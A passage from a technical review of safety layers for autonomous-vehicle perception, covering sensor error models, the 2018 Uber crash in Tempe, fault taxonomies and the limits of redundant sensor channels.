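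The shield was tested on a simulated taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. With a higher probability that the set of possible states contained the true state, the robot was less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. But the sets were also larger, and the robot got stuck more often because no action was safe for every state in the set. At 95 per cent, the robot was more likely to complete its run than with a shield that relied on a single estimate, but at 99 per cent and above it was less likely.

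Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the risk over a whole run, provided that perception is perfect and the robot never gets stuck. If each permitted action carries a risk of at most *λ*, the risk over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − *λ*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At the strictest setting they tested, *λ* is 10 per cent, so the limit for 30 steps is 96 per cent. The actual risk may be far lower, but a limit that high provides almost no assurance. They have not proved that the robot is safe when perception is imperfect, because the 95 per cent figure applies to images like those used to set up the method, and the shield changes the robot's route and therefore the images it encounters.

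### Correcting the reading instead of stopping

A car on a motorway cannot stop every time its perception is uncertain. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore replaces each reading with a more cautious one and lets the car continue. The method uses the contract in reverse to find all the true states that could have produced a reading. This set is the preimage again, now with perception errors included. The method then selects the riskiest of these states and gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would have produced in that state. If a camera in fog measures a vehicle at 40 metres, but the true distance could be anything from 30 to 45, the controller receives 30.

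Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe under two main conditions. The set of possible states must always contain the true one, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition makes sense for braking, since braking hard enough to avoid a vehicle 30 metres ahead is also enough to avoid one 40 metres ahead. It is harder to accept for steering, because a car near the left edge of its lane may be in as much danger as one near the right edge, but the two need to steer in opposite directions.

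The possible states came from a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of a single one. It was trained on about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states from three hours of simulated driving in varied weather.

The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA. The car had to stay in its lane and keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. One neural network detected that vehicle, another detected the lane, and a depth camera helped measure distances. Three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect readings, the car was safe in all of them. With the actual perception system, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather, and either left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73 per cent) safe. In these scenarios, the car took on average 2.8 per cent longer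 than with perfect readings.

Miao and colleagues found that in the remaining 12 failures, the true state was outside the set their network had produced, which violates the first condition of the proof. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, so the proof does not cover the system they tested, although the simulator results are encouraging. An earlier draft was online in 2024, and the vehicle detector, YOLOv8, is several generations old, so a current detector might need less correction.

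The recoveries were not evenly spread across the steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe before correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (modified) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (modified) | 15 | 12 |
| Simple kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same cameras, neural networks and correction method. With simple kinematic steering, the corrected perception was good enough in every scenario, but with Pure Pursuit it was still unsafe in nine. A team that replaced the camera could keep its controller but would have to retrain the correction, because the new camera would make different errors. If it changed the steering software instead, it would have to recheck whether the perception was good enough, even with the same camera.

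## Information lost when the sensor type is hidden

Perception software condenses a large volume of raw measurements into a short description, and no later step can recover what it leaves out. Information theory expresses this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the true state of the surroundings, *Y* the raw sensor data and *Z* the description that the software calculates from *Y*. Then

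*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another. In words, processing a measurement cannot add information about the world. The gap between the two sides is *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), the information that the raw data would still add for a safety layer that already had the description.

A map or a second sensor can add information only because it is another source, so *Y* must then include it. The inequality does not show that raw data is the better input, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. A neural network that finds a pedestrian in an image adds no information to the image, but a safety rule a few dozen lines long could not find the pedestrian in the raw image.

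Suppose the warehouse robot's camera has a dirty lens half the time and, independently, a person is in the aisle half the time. A clean image shows whether the person is there, and a dirty one shows only a blur, so the images carry 0.5 bits of information about whether a person is in the aisle. If the software reports an empty object list for both a clear aisle and a blurred image, the list carries only 0.31 bits. A robot that relies on the list drives towards an undetected person in a quarter of all cases, which it would avoid if it could recognise blurred images and stop. Adding an "image blurred" field restores the full 0.5 bits.

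The safety layer does not need most of the information that perception discards, such as the colour of a stopped van. A loss matters when two situations that require different actions produce the same description.

### The shape of an error

A stereo camera calculates distance from the disparity, the shift between its two images. Jiang, Holzel and colleagues (2026), in *Fisheye Stereo Vision*, give the resulting error for ordinary lenses as

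Δ*Z* = *Z*²Δ*d* / *fB*

where *Z* is the distance ahead, Δ*d* the error in the disparity, *f* the focal length (both in pixels) and *B* the distance between the lenses. Their example has a focal length of 1,222 pixels, lenses one metre apart and a disparity error of 0.2 pixels. Straight ahead, this gives an error of 1.6 centimetres at 10 metres and 1.6 metres at 100 metres. The company they work for, NODAR, sells software for widely spaced cameras. With lenses 30 centimetres apart, the error at 100 metres would be 5.5 metres.

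Radar errors are small in distance and large from side to side, nearly the opposite of the stereo camera's. The radar whose data Possenti and colleagues use has a resolution of 6 centimetres in range but only 0.9 degrees in angle, which is 1.6 metres at a distance of 100 metres. At that distance, the stereo camera can be wrong by 1.6 metres along the road, but each of its pixels covers only 8 centimetres of the road's width.

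If the object list gave a single accuracy of 1.6 metres for both sensors, the safety layer could not tell the two sensors apart. If a parked car were one metre clear of the example car's path, the stereo camera could establish that the path is clear, while the radar alone might not. A layer that allows for 1.6 metres in every direction would brake for the parked car with either sensor.

"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues distinguish resolution (the smallest separation at which a sensor can tell two objects apart), accuracy (closeness to the true value) and precision (agreement between repeated measurements). A lidar with four-nanosecond pulses cannot separate two objects less than 60 centimetres apart, but it may locate a single object to within a much smaller distance. The comparison between stereo and radar is therefore rough, because the radar figures are resolutions and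 the stereo figure is not.

*Cubic Range Error Model for Stereo Vision with Illuminators* (2018) shows that stereo error grows with the cube of distance, rather than the square, when the cameras depend on their own light source, such as headlights at night. Doubling the distance then multiplies the error by eight instead of four. For radar, Kotani and Oba (2024) had to treat the vertical direction of each measurement as uncertain in *Depth Estimation fusing Image and Radar Measurements with Uncertain Directions*, and used lidar during training to identify the directions that could be correct.

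*er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), which describes the software of an autonomous racing car, gives measured position errors for a complete system. Within 100 metres, the fused position of another car was wrong by up to 10.4 metres lengthwise and 4.4 metres sideways. Beyond 100 metres, where only the radar detected the other car, some errors exceeded 97 metres in both directions, partly because the tracking filter failed on the banked track. Most of the average 3.4-metre lengthwise difference at close range arose because the software located the rear of the other car, while the reference position was that of an antenna on top. An object list therefore also has to include which point on the object its position refers to.

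A covariance matrix restores most of the lost information about the shape of the position error, using three numbers for a position on the ground and six for a position in space. *Accurate Cooperative Sensor Fusion by Parameterized Covariance Generation* (2022) describes software that calculates a matrix for each observation from the sensor's error model and the measured distance. For the lidar and cameras in that work, distance was a good predictor of error both along and across the line of sight.

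The numbers are easy to send, but someone has to measure the error model for every sensor, and again for conditions such as darkness. A covariance also describes a symmetrical error, but stereo errors are asymmetrical. With a disparity error of two pixels, the camera in the example could measure the distance to a vehicle 100 metres away as anything from 86 to 120 metres.

### Measured and inferred speed

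Radar measures speed through the Doppler effect, the shift in echo frequency caused by an object's motion. According to *Displaced Sensor Automotive Radar Imaging* (2020), each point in a radar point cloud has a range, direction, Doppler value and echo strength. An object list usually merges this measured speed with speeds that other software inferred from successive positions.

An inferred speed is out of date whenever the speed is changing. Suppose the vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². After half a second its speed is 16 m/s, but the speed inferred from the distance it covered is 18 m/s. Using 18 m/s in the RSS formula makes the required gap 4.25 metres too short. A tracker that also estimates acceleration would do better, but it needs time to detect the braking. A tracker can also link detections of two different vehicles and calculate a plausible speed that neither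 of them has.

Doppler has a different weakness, because it measures only movement towards or away from the sensor. If a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left walks straight across the road at 1.5 m/s, her walking adds only about 0.2 m/s to the closing speed the radar measures. The software has to infer the rest of her velocity from her changing position.

Two fields that apply to any sensor would therefore be more useful than a "Doppler" label: the covariance of the velocity, and the length of time over which the software estimated it. The covariance would be narrow along a radar's line of sight and wide across it. The time would be one frame for a Doppler measurement and several frames for an inferred speed. The second field is harder to fill in for a tracking filter, which gives older measurements less and less weight and has no definite cut-off.

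### Two reports from one sensor

Agreement between two independent sensors is good evidence that an object exists. If both reports come from the same sensor, the second adds no evidence. This can easily happen when a safety layer receives the radar's own object list as well as a fused list that already includes the radar's detections.

Suppose two lists each give an obstacle a 90 per cent probability of existing, and the prior probability was 50 per cent. If the reports are independent, the combined probability is 98.8 per cent, but if both repeat one radar echo, it should stay at 90. A car that brakes hard above 95 per cent would therefore brake for a possible false detection if it treated the repeated echo as two independent reports. Treating copies as independent would also make the car underestimate position errors. Averaging ten independent measurements with an error of 0.5 metres reduces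 the error to 0.16 metres, while averaging ten copies of one measurement leaves it at 0.5.

The safety layer can avoid double counting if every report lists the sources behind it. The sources can be anonymous numbers, since the layer only has to detect that two reports both used, say, source 3. Every fusion and tracking step has to preserve the list, however. Without it, the layer can still use the more reliable of the two reports and ignore their agreement, but it then gains nothing when independent sensors agree.

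### The age of the data

Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds artificial faults to recorded sensor data. One fault delays frames by up to eight frame intervals. That is up to 0.8 seconds for their camera and lidar, which record ten frames per second, and up to two seconds for their radar, which records four. In two seconds the example car travels 50 metres, so a stopped vehicle reported at 100 metres may be only 50 metres away.

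The remedy is to send the time when the sensor took the measurement. This differs from the age of a track, which is how long the software has been following the object. The safety layer can then subtract the distance the car has travelled since the measurement from the measured distance to a stationary vehicle, but if that vehicle is moving, the safety layer also has to allow for what the other driver may have done since then.

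This field adds little overhead and applies to every sensor, but all the sensors need a common clock. A fused position may also combine measurements of different ages, in which case the cautious choice is to report the age of the oldest. A faulty sensor can also repeat its last good frame with a new timestamp. The safety layer can sometimes detect this without knowing the sensor type. For example, if the car drives at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, the reported distance should fall by 25 metres every second. If the distance stays the same, the data may be frozen, or the vehicle may be moving in the same direction at the same speed as the car. The layer can distinguish the two if the list also contains objects that cannot move.

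### Signs of degradation

Raw data often show that a sensor is degrading before it misses an object. Glare saturates part of an image, dirt on a lidar's window leaves a blind patch, and fog weakens its echoes. In the simple fog model that Possenti and colleagues use to set the severity of their artificial faults, an echo from distance *r* weakens by a factor of exp(−2*σr*), where *σ* is 3.912 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, an echo from 50 metres away has only 2 per cent of its clear-air strength. The lidar may still detect a vehicle there, and the object list may be the same as on a clear day until the echo becomes too weak to detect and the vehicle disappears from the list.

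Degradation can also add false objects to what a system perceives. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where an insect landed on a rear camera. The software that combined several cameras into a view of the surroundings produced a giant fly that seemed to block the way.

The object-list fields for blocked parts of the view and for detection range, described earlier, would restore this information. To fill them in, the supplier needs diagnostic software for each sensor, and that software can be wrong. If a lidar receives no echoes from the road surface, for example, the road may be wet or the laser may be failing.

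### Rejected classes and tracking history

A classifier may give an object a 40 per cent chance of being a bicycle, 35 per cent of being a vehicle and 25 per cent of being a pedestrian. If the object list contains only "bicycle, 40 per cent", a safety rule that protects pedestrians will not be triggered. The software may also discard the object's earlier positions when it changes the class. Both happened before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

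The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. At about 10 p.m., it was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman walked across the road ahead, pushing a bicycle, at a place without a crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the system had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
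|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
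| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. The woman was moving across the road throughout, but whenever the system changed her class, it stopped using the earlier positions that showed this movement. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

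The system lost more information when it switched from radar to lidar. The radar had estimated her speed when it first detected her. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object and could not determine her speed.

The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), stopping within these limits takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact.

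Perception was only part of the cause. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking in an emergency. The system was also programmed not to brake at full strength if it could no longer prevent the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the system recognised the danger would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

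Volvo's own emergency braking was also switched off. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the two companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep all of an object's earlier positions when its class changes. The company ran a later version on the recorded sensor data and told the NTSB that this version would have correctly classified the woman 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information. However, Uber ran the test itself, and the new version included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much the tracking history contributed.

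An object list could restore the lost information by including a probability for every class and a history of positions. Three seconds of positions at ten per second is only 30 points per object. The safety layer could also store the history itself, if each object kept the same identification number when its class changed. It could then extend the woman's path across the road without deciding whether she was a pedestrian or a cyclist. This would cause more false alarms, because the same rule would predict a collision for many people who walk up to the kerb and stop there.

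### Describing failures by their effects

Uber's system reported no sensor failures on the day of the crash, and technicians had recalibrated its sensors five days earlier. A search for broken sensors would therefore have missed the problem, but a description of the output error, "crossing object reported as stationary", would have captured it. Nascimento and colleagues test this approach in a study that first appeared in October 2025 and that they revised in November 2026.

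Researchers simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five other vehicles with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. They inserted six types of error between the perception and control software, without simulating a cause for any of them. Of 18,356 runs, 8,695 had no added errors and served as the baseline. These runs still included some ordinary sensor noise, and their odds of a collision were about 1 to 100. The table shows how many times higher the odds were with each type of error.

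| Error | Collision odds relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 |
| Directions wrong by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
| One vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Data 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 |
| Distances wrong by up to 100 per cent | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

These averages combine errors with very different effects. Shifting every direction 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while shifts to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but 0.29 seconds made no significant difference. When an error hid the third vehicle in the line or added a false one in that position, there were fewer collisions than in the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of the junction and the timing of the traffic. The ranking is therefore specific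 to this junction and to a simple control program that waited for a gap in the traffic.

The study also reports that the added errors reduced the average distance to the nearest vehicle from 8.6 to 7.0 metres, but the errors alone cannot explain this. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once, at the start of a run, whether the error would occur. The probabilities ranged from 1 to 50 per cent, so the error was present in only about 18 per cent of those runs. Yet the average distance across all of those runs was 1.73 metres below the baseline. If the error-free runs had matched the baseline, the runs with errors would have had to average 9.5 metres below it, which is impossible because the baseline was only 8.6 metres. Something else must have differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The collision results look more reliable, because collisions rose with the probability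 of an error and did not change significantly at 1 or 5 per cent.

The study shows that engineers can describe a failure by its effect, add it at the interface and measure the consequences without naming a sensor. This is useful for testing a sensor-agnostic safety layer, which has to cope with a vehicle missing from its input whatever the cause. To estimate the risk on a real car, engineers also need to know how often each error occurs and in which situations, which depends on the sensors.

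### Describing failures by their causes

Possenti and colleagues classify failures by cause instead. Their taxonomy, from November 2026, has five categories that apply to cameras, lidar and radar:

- **Hardware:** for example, a cracked lens or a weak laser.
- **Environmental:** for example, rain, glare or radio interference.
- **Calibration:** for example, a sensor that vibration has moved out of position.
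- **Software:** errors inside the sensor itself, such as lost or late frames.
- **Synergistic:** combinations, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture.

The fault categories are the same for every sensor, but many of the faults in them differ. The accompanying software contains 94 fault routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Even a shared fault can have different effects. When a sensor silently stops sending new data, the camera routine repeats the last good frame, while the lidar and radar routines produce empty frames. In an object list, the repeated frames might look like traffic that has stopped getting closer, and the empty frames like an empty road.

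The taxonomy also shows why a health field for each sensor is not enough. A lidar that has shifted on its mount can pass its own checks while every position it reports is wrong. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors with one another to find such faults. They recommend health indicators designed for each sensor type to detect hardware and environmental faults, and checks on the timing and order of frames to detect software faults. Only the timing and order checks would be simple to do without knowing the sensor type.

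The work offers a vocabulary and a test tool but does not measure how well any diagnosis performs. Its examples apply one fault at a time to a single frame from each sensor. Nobody has yet matched the severity levels to measurements from damaged sensors.

A description by effect, such as a detection range of 40 metres, gives the safety layer the information it needs immediately but omits how long the problem will last. Fog may clear within minutes, but a failing laser will not recover, so the car should probably finish its trip and go for repair. A field that marks the problem as temporary, intermittent or permanent would supply the missing information without naming the fault.

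### When metadata makes the layer sensor-specific

One obvious way to address all these losses is to attach the missing facts as metadata, which is data about how the sensors produced the description. Reichert and colleagues note that software engineers often think of sensor abstraction as a common interface that may supply details of the sensor setup separately. They cite CAM-Convs, a method that gives a neural network the camera's parameters along with each image. This considerably improved distance estimates when the training and test images came from different cameras.

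A neural network can learn from examples how to use sensor metadata, but in a small safety layer an engineer has to write a rule for it. A rule such as "if a camera supplied the distance and the sun is low, add five metres" uses the metadata correctly but makes the layer sensor-specific.

A field is generic if a sensor not yet invented could fill it in and the safety rule can use the value regardless of which sensor supplied it. In practice, this means expressing the value in terms the rule already uses, such as metres, seconds and probabilities.

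| Sensor-specific fact | Generic field |
|---|---|
| Stereo camera with lenses 30 cm apart | Position covariance |
| Speed from Doppler | Velocity covariance and time span of the estimate |
| Detected by the front radar | Anonymous source number |
| Eighth frame in the camera's queue | Time of measurement |
| Glare in the left half of the image | Detection range in each direction |
| Lidar changed the class to bicycle | Probability of every class, and past positions |

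A message can have the same format for every sensor but a different meaning for each. Any sensor could report a health score of 70 per cent, but the safety layer cannot convert that score into a speed limit without a definition of what 70 per cent means for that sensor. "Fog" has the same problem, even though it describes the weather, because the same fog can blind a lidar and barely affect a radar. The safety layer can use a detection range of 40 metres without this sensor-specific information.

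Converting from the left column to the right requires detailed knowledge of the sensor, so it has to happen before the data reach the safety layer. The layer stays small, but its safety also depends on the conversion software.

Source numbers are the hardest case. They prevent the safety layer from counting one sensor twice, but they don't show when the same condition could affect two sources, such as two cameras facing a low sun. The supplier could also declare which sources are likely to fail together and under what conditions. This would keep sensor names out of the interface, but whoever writes the declaration would still need to know that both sources are cameras.

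## Shared failures and safety layers built on one sensor

A safety layer that uses the same description of the surroundings as the planner cannot react to anything missing from that description. This is the main objection to sensor-agnostic safety layers. Adding fields for the error and age of each object's data does not solve this problem, because a missed object has no entry in the description.

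The standard approach is to build separate perception channels on different types of sensor and have the safety layer compare their outputs. The comparison can be sensor-agnostic, but its value depends on how often the channels fail at the same time. In a common-cause failure, one cause, such as fog or a wrong clock, makes several supposedly separate channels fail together.

### Three channels and a vote

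Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three independently engineered subsystems, each based on a different technology. Each subsystem classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. If only one subsystem misses a danger or reports one that does not exist, the other two outvote it.

Let *p* be the probability that a subsystem makes a safety-critical miss in an hour of driving. If two subsystems failed independently, they would both miss with probability *p*². The researchers allow for some dependence and assume only that the subsystems are "one side *c*-approximate independent":

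*P*[A and B both miss] ≤ *c* × *P*[A misses] × *P*[B misses]

With *c* = 1, the two subsystems fail together no more often than independent ones would, while with *c* = 10 they may do so ten times as often. The vote produces a miss only if at least two subsystems miss, and three subsystems make three pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3*cp*². The same bound applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6*cp*².

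The target is 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. If *p* is 10<sup>−5</sup> and *c* is 1, the bound is 6 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, which meets the target. The vote also makes testing feasible. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a formula which implies that showing an error rate below *p* with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/*p* error-free trials. If each hour counts as a trial, testing the whole system directly takes three billion hours, while testing one subsystem to 10<sup>−5</sup> takes 300,000.

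The saving depends on *c*. At *p* = 10<sup>−5</sup>, the car misses the target if *c* is above about 1.7. Counting joint failures is not a practical way to show that *c* is below this limit, because it would take about 18 billion hours without a joint failure, six times as long as the test that the vote was supposed to replace. Evidence that *c* is small therefore has to come from analyzing the causes of failure.

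Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make that case by comparing sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss objects in them, while a lidar may report ghosts where its light reflects off particles in the air. The researchers count misses and ghosts separately, so these errors do not count as shared failures. However, fog also weakens a lidar's echoes, so both sensors can miss objects at once. The researchers expect vehicles to drive more slowly in fog, which would reduce the danger of braking for a ghost.

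### Two channels and a hidden time window

Weast reaches a similar conclusion with two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each may fail once in 10<sup>4</sup> hours in a way that matters for safety. Weast multiplies the two figures and obtains 10<sup>8</sup> hours between joint failures, ten times the goal of 10<sup>7</sup>.

Hours multiplied by hours give square hours, so the calculation contains a hidden length of time. Suppose failures are independent and each lasts *τ* hours. A joint failure begins when one channel fails while the other is already down. With *T* hours between failures of each channel, this happens about once every

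*T*² / 2*τ*

hours. Weast's 10<sup>8</sup> hours is correct if failures last half an hour. If they last one second, the channels fail together only once in 180 billion hours. But if vibration moves a lidar out of position and nobody notices for 50 hours of driving, the figure for failures of that length is one million hours, which misses the goal. The time needed to discover a failure can therefore matter as much as how often failures occur.

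Weast also describes the result as 10,000 times safer than a human driver. By Weast's figure of 50,000 hours between injury crashes, it would be 2,000 times safer.

Two channels have another disadvantage, which is that neither can outvote the other. If either channel can make the car brake, a danger goes unnoticed only when both miss it, but the car brakes for false detections from both. With one false detection per channel every 10<sup>4</sup> hours, it would brake unnecessarily once every 5,000 hours on average. If both channels must agree before the car brakes, unnecessary braking becomes rare, but a miss by either is enough to cause a crash. A three-way vote needs more hardware but reduces both kinds of error.

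### What a small correlation does

The usual measure of dependence is the correlation coefficient *ρ*, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for two channels that always fail together. If each channel fails with probability *p*, then

*P*(both fail) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each channel misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are uncorrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in 100 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to about once in a million, and the correlation term then accounts for almost all the joint failures. Making each channel ten times more reliable would then reduce joint failures only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent channels. The RSS vote with *p* = 10<sup>−5</sup> needs a correlation below about 0.000007.

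A correlation of 0.01 can arise solely because the same obstacles are difficult for both sensors, without a more obvious cause such as a shared power supply. Suppose 1 per cent of the obstacles are stationary vehicles, and neither channel misses anything else. Each channel then misses one stationary vehicle in 100. Even if the misses are independent within that group, both channels miss one stationary vehicle in 10,000, which is one obstacle in a million overall. This gives a correlation of 0.01 across all obstacles.

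BMW met this problem with its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) starts with a simplified example in which a camera, a lidar and a radar vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Assuming the sensors fail independently, the researchers estimate that the vote fails in 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

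Werling and colleagues explain that the assumption may fail because radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty telling a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it. They conclude that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce such common factors but not eliminate them.

Their solution is to estimate each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, such as a stationary obstacle in the lane. This would give the correct answer in the invented example above, because the engineers would multiply the two failure rates of 1 in 100 for stationary vehicles and then allow for how rarely such vehicles occur. BMW models any dependence that remains within a scenario with a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which uncertain quantities directly influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. The team runs test-track experiments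 to find which factors matter. It keeps a factor with a weak effect in the model if that factor affects several channels, because it can still raise the overall risk.

This justifies redundancy more convincingly than the general argument that the sensors rely on different physics, but it requires detailed knowledge of the sensors. The voting code can stay the same when a sensor changes, but the estimate of how often the vote fails has to be revised.

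### Measurements of shared errors

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks make independent errors. They trained networks to classify handwritten characters and small photographs, and made them increasingly different by varying the training data, network design and random starting values. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60. If two such networks have the same error rate, the second is wrong on at least about 60 per cent of the inputs the first gets wrong, so it can catch at most about 40 per cent of the first one's errors.

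The researchers also retrained groups of up to five networks with a penalty for making the same mistakes. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Using different views worked better. To roughly imitate different sensors, the researchers projected three-dimensional models of digits onto flat images from up to five directions, one for each network. Correlations fell further, but not enough to save as much test data as would be possible if the networks failed independently.

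These are toy datasets, and five views of one digit have more in common than a camera image and a radar echo, so the study is little help in estimating the correlation to expect on a car. It does show that separate development teams and separate training data are not enough to justify assuming independence.

Real driving data give a similar result. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares which labelled objects a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector found in the same recordings. The table uses the paper's results for 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

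| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same objects more often than they would if their errors were independent. Part of the overall correlation arises because distant objects are hard for both to detect. The correlation is therefore lower within most distance bands, but it persists even within 10 metres.

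The sensors do complement each other to some extent, but the benefit of a second sensor depends on the type of object. The camera was the only sensor to find 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks, because small objects return few lidar points.

The miss rates are far higher than those of a complete driving system. They come from single frames, without tracking, and include distant and partly hidden objects. An object also counts as missed if the detector found it but placed it too inaccurately. Most of these misses would not have been safety-critical. The study did not include radar or separate the results by weather.

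This table is not a reliable source for *c*, because the highest possible ratio of joint misses to the number predicted by independence depends on the miss rate. The overall ratio was 1.5, apparently within the limit of 1.7 for the RSS vote, but when one sensor misses more than half of all objects, the ratio cannot reach 2, however strongly the errors depend on each other. At a miss rate of 10<sup>−5</sup>, it could reach 100,000. Nobody knows whether the measured correlations would persist at such low rates. If the lowest of them, 0.16, held for two channels that each miss one obstacle in 10,000, they would miss the same obstacle about 1,600 times as often as independent channels.

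Some common causes also lie outside the sensors. Possenti and colleagues point out that late data and calibration errors corrupt measurements before fusion.

### Sensors that duplicate part of each other's work

Voting also requires that every channel can detect what is being voted on. The example car's radar and lidar may outvote its camera about a stopped vehicle, but they cannot detect the colour of a traffic light.

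Counting sensors is a poor measure of redundancy because different sensors preserve different parts of the information that the car needs. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) credit this point to Cassel and colleagues (2020) and build on it in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*. They start from the operational design domain, list the capabilities that each driving condition requires, such as detecting obstacles in rain, and then determine which must survive each fault. This depends on what the car has to do after the fault, since continuing the trip at reduced speed requires more than stopping at the roadside.

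A proposed design must retain enough of each capability, both overall and in each direction that matters. A car that has lost its rear radar may still detect vehicles well in general but be unable to change lanes safely. The method compares costs only among designs that meet both requirements.

To combine sensors, Ferreira and Fallahi give each one a score *q* between 0 and 1 for a capability and calculate

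1 − (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)…

Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.94. In the paper, the formula represents only the shrinking benefit of each additional sensor. It is expressly not the probability that at least one of two independent sensors works, although the calculation is the same. Engineers have to model correlated failures separately, so a safety case could not use 0.94 as a detection rate.

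The test case for the method was an invented car with invented scores. Removing components offered little benefit, while combining functions or moving sensors gave more designs that passed. The best design reduced the modelled cost by 5.55 per cent. These numbers do not apply to any real vehicle, but the approach is useful for a sensor-agnostic layer because it defines requirements as capabilities and directions.

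### A lidar check with calculated limits

If the difficult evidence always depends on the sensor, engineers may do better to choose one sensor and learn exactly what it can detect, which is the best argument for a single-sensor safety layer. The proof for a layer built on a known lidar can include the step from laser reflections to obstacles, while the proof for a sensor-agnostic layer has to assume that step is correct.

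*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety layer for missed obstacles. The paper reviews four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control in which the systems failed to detect an obstacle or disregarded one. The safety layer runs a simple lidar detector alongside the main driving software. It brakes if the detector finds an obstacle that is missing from the main software's object list and could lie in the car's path.

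The detector can be simple because it does not need to identify what it detects. To avoid a collision, the car needs the distance to the nearest edge of an obstacle and a line on the road that it must not cross. The detector may underestimate the distance, since that only makes the car more cautious, but any overestimate must have a known limit.

The algorithm, Depth Clustering, contains no neural network. A spinning lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so it produces a column of points in each direction. The algorithm starts at the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope between each point and the next. The slope is close to zero along a flat road and close to 90 degrees up the back of a van. Once the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats that point and all those above it as an obstacle.

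Because these steps are explicit, Bansal and colleagues could calculate which obstacles the algorithm will always find, a result they call a detectability model. At a distance *D*, a beam that leaves the lidar at height *H* and points downwards at an angle *ξ* has a height of

*H* − *D* tan *ξ*

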